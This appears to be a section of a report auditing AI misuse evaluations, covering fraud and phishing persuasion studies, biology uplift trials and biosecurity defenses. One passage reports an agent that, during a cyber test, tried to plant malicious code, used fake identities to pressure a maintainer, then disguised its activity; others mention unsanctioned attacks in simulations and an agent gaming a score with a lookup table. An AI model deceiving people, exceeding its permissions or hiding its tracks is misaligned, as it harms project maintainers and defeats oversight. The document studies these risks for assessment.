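The framework includes very few assumptions about targets because the lonely person on the dating site and the employee with access to the company's money exist only as descriptions in the prompts. The prompts stay the same whatever the model answers, so no target falls in love, becomes suspicious or asks for a video call. A ready-to-use script gets the same grade whether it would fool half its readers or none. The register entry for victim behavior should therefore be "absent", with the direction of bias "unclear".

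The average also depends on an assumption about the attacker. It includes many refusals from well-protected models, but a criminal can choose the most helpful model. Among models with deliberately weakened safety training, 22.5 percent of answers were at least ready to use, compared with 5.6 percent overall. At the higher rate, a twelve-prompt conversation would yield between two and three usable answers on average.

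AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* also has a weak baseline. It states that most of the models' output created no more risk than a basic internet search, but the researchers relied on experts' judgment instead of measuring what a person could find by searching. They tested only text, although much reported AI fraud uses images or video. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the finding is overdue for a retest.

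### One maintainer's refusal

In July 2026, AISI inadvertently saw how a real person responds to an AI system's deception. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during a cyber test with live internet access. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

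Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this wasn't misuse in the usual sense. But it is better evidence about victims than every trial above in one way, because the maintainer hadn't signed up for a study or received a warning. The agent also adapted when someone challenged the code in public. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

But one refusal rules out very little, because a tactic that worked on 19 out of 20 maintainers would still fail on the first one 5 percent of the time. Maintainers also routinely review strangers' code, which may make them more suspicious than a bookkeeper. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

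In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Later tests like this one are evidence about how often agents try such attacks, but they don't settle how often people would give in.

### When a less convincing message earns more

All these trials treat a more persuasive message as a more dangerous one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a counterargument by the security researcher Cormac Herley. He argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write messages that most people will recognize as scams, so that only the most gullible reply.

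The reason is the cost of false positives, meaning people who reply but never pay. Suppose a scammer writes to 10,000 people, of whom 10 would eventually pay $2,000 each. Talking to each person who replies costs the scammer $20 of time. A convincing email draws replies from 9 of the 10 payers and 999 other people, while a crude one draws replies from 6 payers and 20 other people.

| | Convincing email | Crude email |
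|---|---|---|
| Replies from payers | 9 | 6 |
| Replies from others | 999 | 20 |
| Income | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost at $20 per reply | $20,160 | $520 |
| Profit at $20 per reply | −$2,160 | $11,480 |
| Profit at $0.20 per reply | $17,798 | $11,995 |

When each reply costs the attacker $20, the convincing email gets almost 40 times as many replies as the suspicious one but loses money. A researcher who measured only the response rate would wrongly judge the convincing email the greater threat. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that researchers should perhaps test whether models can write intentionally suspicious messages that select the best victims.

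The last row shows why AI may weaken Herley's argument. If a model conducts the conversations for 20 cents each, talking to people who never pay costs the scammer almost nothing, and the convincing email earns more. With these numbers, it earns more whenever handling a reply costs less than about $6. A scammer with a cheap and capable chatbot no longer needs to screen out skeptics, so a test of average persuasiveness becomes more relevant as the cost of conversation falls.

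The argument also applies only to scams that take work after the first reply, such as romance and advance-fee scams. A fake login page collects passwords automatically, and a criminal trying to get into the accounting firm may need only one, so the click rate among ordinary employees is a sensible measure for that attack. For a romance scam, researchers would learn more from the share of people who eventually pay, how much they lose, and how much effort the scammer wastes on people who never pay.

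### What phishing counts can show

If AI made phishing much more profitable, we might expect the number of attacks to rise. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for such a rise after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and didn't find one. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit that tracks attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the shutdown of Freenom, a provider of free domain names. The numbers then stayed roughly stable.

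Losing a source of free web addresses seems to have affected phishing more than gaining a free writing tool did, which suggests that writing emails wasn't what limited phishing at the time. Growth before ChatGPT also supports this. In FBI figures cited by Heiding and colleagues, reports rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and most of that increase must have come before 2023.

Newer attack counts don't yet show what criminals have done with current models. *Engineered Persuasion*, from September 2026, cites the APWG's count of 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, before any 2026 model was released.

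A flat total of phishing emails could also hide a growing problem. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. If that is right, ten times as much spear phishing would raise the total by less than 1 percent.

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures in Heiding and Lermen. That is roughly $33,000 for each of about 147,000 victims, far more than the $136 per success in the 2024 profit estimate. The two figures cover different crimes, and people may be more likely to report large losses, but an analyst who used $136 for every kind of fraud would still miss most of the losses. Detecting an effect of AI would require yearly statistics that separate targeted messages from bulk ones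 and record what each victim lost.

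## Checking the participants and laboratories in biology uplift studies

Biology uplift studies measure how far people get with an early part of the work, with and without AI. They stop long before there could be a victim because researchers can't carry out a harmless biological attack the way they can send a harmless phishing email to a real employee. The first assumptions to check are about who the participants are and what is available to them in the laboratory.

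*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" as a main label for studies because the word doesn't specify the design, the quantity researchers are estimating or the direction of the effect. An auditor therefore has to find out what improved, for whom, and compared with what.

### Three kinds of study

| Design | What participants produce | What remains untested |
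|---|---|---|
| Written plan | A document that experts grade | Whether anyone could carry it out |
| Computer-based task | Answers, designs or code | Hands-on skill |
| Harmless laboratory work | A physical result that staff can measure | Obtaining materials, joining the steps together, causing harm |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different study designs. A model could triple someone's score on a computer-based test and make no difference to their laboratory work.

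### Written plans: RAND's exercise with 2023 models

The best-known early study is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organization RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

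Teams with AI averaged 3.30 and teams without it averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). With so few teams, the published scores are compatible with anything from AI lowering the average by about 1.2 points to raising it by about 0.8, so the result doesn't show that AI had no effect.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had AI. Scores for the four internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and one team spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario. RAND also ran three extra teams, all with AI. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. The third was skilled at getting around AI safeguards and came first, with 5.24. Its plan did not go through the formal scoring discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.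 Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's biology score to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model.

One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the exercise tested safeguards and ability together. Its result applies to 2023 models with their safeguards on. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's study of GPT-4 with 100 participants was similarly inconclusive and found at most a mild improvement that could have been due to chance.

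### Computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. The study recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and typically did one programming task, either with or without AI.

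Accuracy rose from about 5 percent among novices without AI to just over 17 percent among those with it, so most answers were still wrong. That is an increase of about three and a half times. The headline claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on a ratio of odds, not a ratio of accuracy rates.

On one of the eight sets of tasks, participants with AI scored no better than those without it (0.534 versus 0.582). Both groups had received the main research paper behind the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need for a literature search, where AI might have helped most. Incomplete instructions and some model refusals also affected that set. An auditor who reads "no uplift" should therefore check what both groups received before they started.

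Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time, so the comparison doesn't show that AI turned novices into experts.

### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, half studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

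The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
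| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from pooled data | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. AI made no detectable difference to it. The pooled estimate came from an analysis the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

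Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the other. The main analysis counts them as failures. The losses were nearly equal, so they probably didn't create or hide a large difference. The results for regular attenders may be closer to those of a determined attacker, who would be unlikely to quit after a few weeks. But excluding people after random assignment weakens the comparison, and p = 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and didn't correct for testing several tasks.

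Low completion rates are the bigger problem. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial using the same kind of test would need roughly 250 people per group, more than three times as many, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

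AI appeared more helpful when the researchers counted partial progress, which a study of final success alone would have missed. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and it finished the easiest core task about six days sooner. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent.

### A pilot in which staff helped

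*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day exercise. Five used only the internet, and the other five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone could try twice.

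| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the intended product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper gives no uncertainty intervals. If AI had no effect, a gap in its favor at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time on the first attempt and about half the time after two attempts. The text reports one additional success in the internet group on the second attempt, but the totals and the table of individual results show two. All ten participants appear in that table, so dropout isn't a concern.

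The help from staff matters more to an auditor. When participants got stuck, an expert offered brief guidance to help them complete as much of the exercise as possible. The results therefore overstate what a novice could do alone. They probably also understate the contribution of AI, because participants without AI could get expert help as well as use the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise was too easy for the internet group to reveal much uplift, and that the help makes even this finding unreliable.

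In their early trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Advice that works on one machine may fail on another, so the equipment in a study should match what the imagined attacker would have.

### What a trial supplies and withholds

A condition can affect the estimate of an attacker's chance of success differently from the estimate of how much AI adds to that chance. The table uses the conditions in Hong and colleagues' trial.

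| Condition | Attacker's chance of success | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied** | | |
| Equipped laboratory and materials | Overstated | Unclear |
| Safety training and staff | Overstated | Probably little effect |
| Defined tasks with a pass mark | Overstated | Understated if AI helps people choose a goal |
| Test results on some samples within a day | Overstated | Unclear |
| AI without its safety filters | Overstated for ordinary users | Overstated for ordinary users |
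| **Withheld** | | |
| Strong motivation | Understated | Unclear |
| More than eight weeks | Understated | Unclear |
| Money to spend | Understated | Unclear |
| Helpers | Understated | Overstated if a helper could replace AI |
| Prior training | Understated | Understated if training helps people judge AI's answers |

The laboratory is an example of why the last column is often unclear. Without a laboratory, both groups might fail before AI could make any difference, which would shrink AI's contribution. But AI might also help people find and set up equipment, which the trial did not test. Participants did have to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, so the trial tested part of this problem.

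The time limit may also have affected the result. The AI group was ahead at almost every step when the trial ended. With another two months, it might have completed more sequences, or the internet group might have caught up. Each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and wasn't allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker could work every day for a year.

An attacker's motivation is the hardest condition to reproduce. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that payment could imitate some of that motivation, but warn that it might attract people who approach the experiment differently. Researchers can at least record how often participants try again after a failure.

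A trial of novices also doesn't cover attackers with helpers and training. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, stresses in a post for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026) that the trial directly tested only one threat model, a novice trying to do laboratory work. He expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Chan and colleagues think people with some university biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. If so, a result for novices may understate how much AI helps the people more likely to succeed.

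### How participants' use of AI can hide an effect

A trial measures a model and its users together. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of people who use it well, but only 40 percent of participants do. The average success rate in the trial will rise 1.4-fold, and readers won't be able to tell from that average that some people's chances doubled.

That is about the size of Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, though their data don't show that this is what happened. Everyone in their trial had four hours of general training in AI use before random assignment. Total use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. People who used AI more were no more likely to complete the easiest core task. This suggests encouraging everyone to use it more wouldn't be enough, but it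 doesn't rule out an effect of skill. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group became less convinced between week 2 and week 8 that AI was helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. A participant who loses faith in a tool may stop using it before the stage where it would be useful.

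An attacker's persistence affects how many people a study needs. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on how likely an attacker is to give up on AI after a failure. If that chance is 1 percent, they would start with about 100 people in the AI group. The rule makes researchers state how persistent they think an attacker would be, but it doesn't replace a statistical power calculation.

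Whether people should follow an AI's advice depends on whether it is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often outscored novices who had access to them. On two sets of questions, the best model scored 0.492 and 0.605, while the assisted novices scored 0.253 and 0.422. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one core task, and following that advice would have wasted days.

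Participants' clumsy use of AI is realistic when a study's result is applied to an average novice. It biases the estimate when analysts apply the result to a skilled user, or to an attacker who lets an AI agent do the planning. Researchers could measure these cases separately by adding a group with several weeks of AI training and, for written or computer-based tasks, a test of a model working alone.

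### Company trials in 2026

Company trials have been small and have mostly used written tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a published trial, apparently leaving out OpenAI's GPT-4 study. Anthropic's trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan.

Anthropic reported a more demanding version in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

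| Group | People or runs | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | Not stated | 4.0 |

Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The newer Opus model apparently did worse than the older one, but its users had one day less to spread their 16 hours over, and the groups were small. These conditions could easily produce a difference of one failure between two models. The PhD biologists also did not measurably improve on what Mythos Preview produced alone, so poor use of AI probably hid less of the model's ability here than in Zhang and colleagues' study.

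Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. That fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem.

By June, Anthropic was less confident in its reassuring conclusions. In the system card for Mythos 5, it judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, the group that the novice trials leave out.

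The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on expert ratings and team exercises. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. These ratings are opinions about uplift, and with only three chemistry raters, the choice of experts can decide the result.

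Anthropic also had five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, design a defense against an imaginary crop disease in 16 hours. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two specialists' plans from those of the three generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team attempted it without one. The exercise assumes an attacker with a PhD and help from a skilled AI user, almost the opposite of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study.

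In a separate exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to plan an attack, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. Across the exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others kept them in their work. If models keep making such errors, trials with PhD biologists will overstate how much AI helps beginners.

### Does an old null result show that current models are safe?

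Hong and colleagues' trial held its last session in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Most of the work relied on models released before July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Citing the result in December 2026 as evidence about current models assumes that more than a year of progress made no difference.

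There is a good argument that the result still holds. If manual skill was the obstacle in 2025, it probably still is, because people gain that skill through practice, and a model that knows more biology can't practice for them.

But the trial itself gives reasons for doubt. The researchers had expected one core task to be difficult because it seemed to require skills people normally learn from a mentor, but it turned out to be the easiest, and more than half of the internet group completed it. On another core task, a major problem was that models gave wrong information about designs and materials, a mistake that a better model might avoid. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because people overestimate how much of a barrier hands-on skill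 is.

The trial deserves weight as evidence about 2025. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish the core tasks, and both groups did far worse. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk as a result. That was reasonable in February 2026, but the trial doesn't justify a low estimate for every later model. Anthropic treats its recent models as if they could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, though it acknowledges that it can't be sure they do.

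A register entry should read "no significant effect for novices using mid-2025 models", followed by a retest date. The three-month interval that suits cyber tests is unrealistic for these trials. Righetti recommends a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but he thinks later trials could be faster and that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The entry for current models should be "unknown" until someone repeats the trial.

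### Does a better written plan mean a completed attack?

In Anthropic's scoring, one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, so reducing the average number from 6.6 to 4.3 doesn't produce a working protocol. The best protocol from the Mythos Preview group still had two critical failures. A protocol with a perfect score would still leave what Anthropic calls a significant "protocol-to-execution gap", because the work is difficult even for experts.

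Scoring a written protocol can also understate the danger. Participants had to submit their protocol without trying it, whereas someone in a laboratory could notice a problem, ask the model about it and try again. Two remaining mistakes might only delay a patient and capable team, but a beginner may not realize anything has gone wrong.

The best available comparison between designs is between Zhang and colleagues' study and Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models of about the same age. Participants in both had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, though few in the first study used Opus 4. AI increased accuracy on computer-based tasks about 3.5 times, while the estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.4 times, with an interval that includes no effect. The people and tasks were different, so these figures can't be used to convert computer-based results into laboratory results,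 but the gap is a good reason not to apply the larger figure to physical work.

Completing the laboratory tasks wouldn't amount to an attack either. Hong and colleagues excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one process. A real attacker would also have to get past suppliers' checks, and the harm would depend on the public health response.

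Forecasters seem to expect much of an effect to disappear before it changes the risk of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That prediction is a judgment, but researchers could measure the first part of the gap by having the same people write a plan for a harmless task and then carry it out. This would show how often a plan with fewer mistakes leads to a better result in the laboratory.

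## Checking the defenses and populations assumed in biological threat models

An attacker with the necessary laboratory skills would still face several defenses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA might refuse the order, developers of specialized biology software might refuse access, and the police might notice. If an outbreak began, the number of deaths would depend on how soon health agencies detected it, on vaccines, drugs and hospital care, and on the age, health and immunity of the people exposed.

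Threat modelers can estimate how well each of these defenses works, or simply assume that it works or that it fails. Leaving a defense out usually has the same effect as assuming that it fails, unless another number in the model already reflects it, as when a death toll comes from a past epidemic in which hospitals treated patients.

### Four threat models side by side

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it could help a novice create a known biological threat. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) is an independent risk model that estimates the yearly chance that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti was also a senior author on the 2025 laboratory trial.

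The September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues lists eight kinds of organization, from AI developers to public health agencies, and gives each one's duties and the current gap in its defenses. It doesn't calculate a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey in which experts estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without certain defenses.

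| Defense or condition | OpenAI's High threshold | Righetti | Chan and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by DNA suppliers | Absent | One figure, shared with law enforcement | Included, with gaps | With and without a legal requirement |
| Controls on AI | Required once a model crosses the threshold | No new controls assumed | Included, with gaps | With and without |
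| Law enforcement | Absent | One figure, shared with supplier checks | No police or intelligence agency listed | Left to each forecaster |
| Disease detection | Absent | No separate figure | Included, short of resources | Left to each forecaster |
| Vaccines, drugs and hospital care | Absent | No separate figure | Included, short of resources | Left to each forecaster |
| Health and immunity of the exposed population | Absent | No separate figure | Not listed | Left to each forecaster |

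OpenAI has a good reason to leave most of these out. The threshold determines when the company must add safeguards, and it would be reckless to delay them in the hope that a vaccine developed by others will work. But leaving these factors out means that a High rating is not an estimate of deaths.

The value of a defense also depends on the attacker, and Chan and colleagues separate four kinds. Lone actors can get information and troubleshooting from AI but still lack skill and equipment. Organized groups can pool their skills and facilities, so they are better able to use AI's help. States and groups with similar resources are already capable, so they may gain less from AI in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more when combined with specialist staff and advanced facilities. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, already hold some of the permissions that access checks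 are meant to control, so safeguards in an AI model do less to stop them. Righetti's summary table sorts individuals by education but doesn't separate insiders from outsiders, although a supplier check that is a serious obstacle for an outsider may be a formality for an insider.

### One figure for everyone who is stopped

Righetti starts with the number of people with a given level of training. He then estimates the shares of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, who would get past the defenses, and who would try in a given year, as well as how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic. In the main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The 90 percent ranges are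 wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI's help and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

A single row covers both supplier checks and law enforcement. It gives the percentage of capable people who "would still be caught or stopped" as 67 percent for laboratory biologists with PhDs and 33 percent for everyone else. Taken literally, these figures mean that trained biologists are twice as likely to be stopped as beginners, which would be odd.

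The row's label appears to be reversed. In the scenario without AI, about 20 million people have a science or engineering bachelor's degree, and 1 percent of them, or 200,000, could make a virus. If defenses stopped a third of those people, about 134,000 would remain, which is more than the table's total of 89,000 for all groups combined. If a third got through, 66,000 would remain, which fits within the total, although the rounded inputs don't reproduce it exactly on either reading. Anyone who copied the row as labeled would probably conclude that defenses stop two-thirds of the most skilled attackers, when in the model two-thirds of them succeed.

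The row is also the same with and without AI, even though the AI scenario includes help with planning. The model instead doubles the share of less-trained people who would try there. That may be a reasonable simplification, but it should have its own entry in a register.

Righetti gives the 1 percent estimate "absent further mitigations." People who quote the figure without those words present an estimate for a world with no new safeguards as an unconditional forecast.

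### Who has to screen DNA orders

In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order verify the customer's identity and check the order for dangerous sequences. Screening was voluntary in the United States until November 5, 2026, when the government issued a national policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays coverage in *Science*, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen both customers and orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last will apply from about October 2027.

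The policy covers people who receive federal money, which the attacker in a threat model may not. Screening under the policy would affect an attacker without a federal grant only if suppliers applied the same checks to all their customers, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the system as workable for federally funded science and argues that Congress could extend it to everyone else using existing text. Harvard's Belfer Center also notes that no binding US rule covers all private suppliers.

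The policy applies only in the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Funding problems could slow the policy's implementation. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but, according to Wang, worries that the standards agency NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no guaranteed funding.

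A threat model dated December 2026 should assume some screening, but not that it stops every dangerous order. Commercial suppliers already compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences, though Chan and colleagues report that suppliers' practices vary widely.

A register also needs to separate how many suppliers screen from how well they screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), a post from the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, sets 2030 goals for both. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These are targets, so an analyst who enters them as current performance would overstate the defense. They are also percentages of suppliers rather than orders, and a few large suppliers may handle most orders.

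Monrad and colleagues also want public information to leave potential attackers unsure which suppliers screen poorly, which limits what an auditor should publish. A trusted reviewer can check individual suppliers and release only an overall result, much as an outside party can confirm the settings of a hazardous cyber test.

### Can access controls keep a tool out of reach?

Managed access means developers give a tool only to users they have vetted. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access, which they expect to reduce misuse and let developers oversee how people use the tools.

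This can't restrict a tool that anyone can already download. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI biology tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, so developers don't seem to have restricted the riskier tools more.

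Managed access also assumes that people can't easily rebuild a restricted tool. The UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested this in October 2026. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked four AI coding agents to rebuild selected functions of three ordinary research tools. The agents had no internet access but received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

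| Tool | Original code | Best genuine result, as a share of the original's score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool (unnamed) | Private | 102% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Public | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Public | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

The agents were optimizing for a single measure, so scores above 100 percent don't mean that they built better tools. On the most complex tool, one agent scored well by returning known structures from a lookup table, which the researchers counted as a failure to do the task.

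AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents the work as a test of managed access, but several conditions may have made rebuilding easier. The researchers supplied the training data, which the developer of a restricted tool could keep private. Only one of the three tools had private code, and the measure for that tool was so easy that every agent scored close to 100 percent. An automated check found signs that agents remembered published details in 17 of 24 attempts to rebuild ProteinMPNN, compared with 3 of 24 for the private tool.

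The time limit may have made the RFdiffusion3 test too hard. Even the tool's published code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware, so the agents' failure is weak evidence that complex tools are safe from copying.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code doesn't by itself guarantee control over what a tool can do. That seems right for simple tools with published methods. Private training data may be a stronger barrier, but they didn't test it. Refusals by coding agents are another possible defense. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but two of the four agents that took part ran on open-weight models, which their developers can't take back.

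Some developers also leave dangerous material out of a tool's training data. AISI found this effective in open protein models but "not necessarily durable". GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering isn't enough and recommends verifying users of powerful tools. Verification still makes sense after the ReproBAIT result, because it deters some people and creates a record of the rest, but a threat model shouldn't assume it stops everyone. The Frontier Model Forum adds that agents and biology tools may have combined abilities that testing either one alone doesn't reveal, so the register should record whether anyone tested them together.

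### After an outbreak begins

The Belfer Center calls outbreak detection "too reactive" because health systems often recognize a threat only after it has started to spread. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help by finding pathogens in wastewater and clinical samples, but warn about biased sampling, incomplete reference data and uneven coverage. A city with regular wastewater testing and a rural district with one clinic would not detect the same outbreak on the same day, so a single national detection time hides local differences.

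Treatment varies in a similar way. A vaccine reduces deaths only if it works against the disease and people get it in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom Wang quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many measures. She wants more resources for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics.

Governments are adding to these defenses. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a UK laboratory in October with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. But an estimate for 2026 should not count the laboratory as a defense until it has produced something that health agencies use.

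Righetti's model can account for a public health response only through the 20 percent chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Both figures are the same in the scenarios with and without AI. An analyst estimating the benefit of faster detection couldn't tell from the summary table how much detection the 20 percent already assumes.

### Where the casualty figure comes from

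Four casualty figures appear in this literature, and they have different purposes:

- **More than 50 people killed or seriously injured:** part of the legal definition of a catastrophic risk in California and New York, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.
- **Thousands killed or gravely injured:** part of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- **More than 100,000 deaths:** the smallest epidemic that counted in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.
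- **2.5 million deaths:** Righetti's estimate for an attack that becomes an epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

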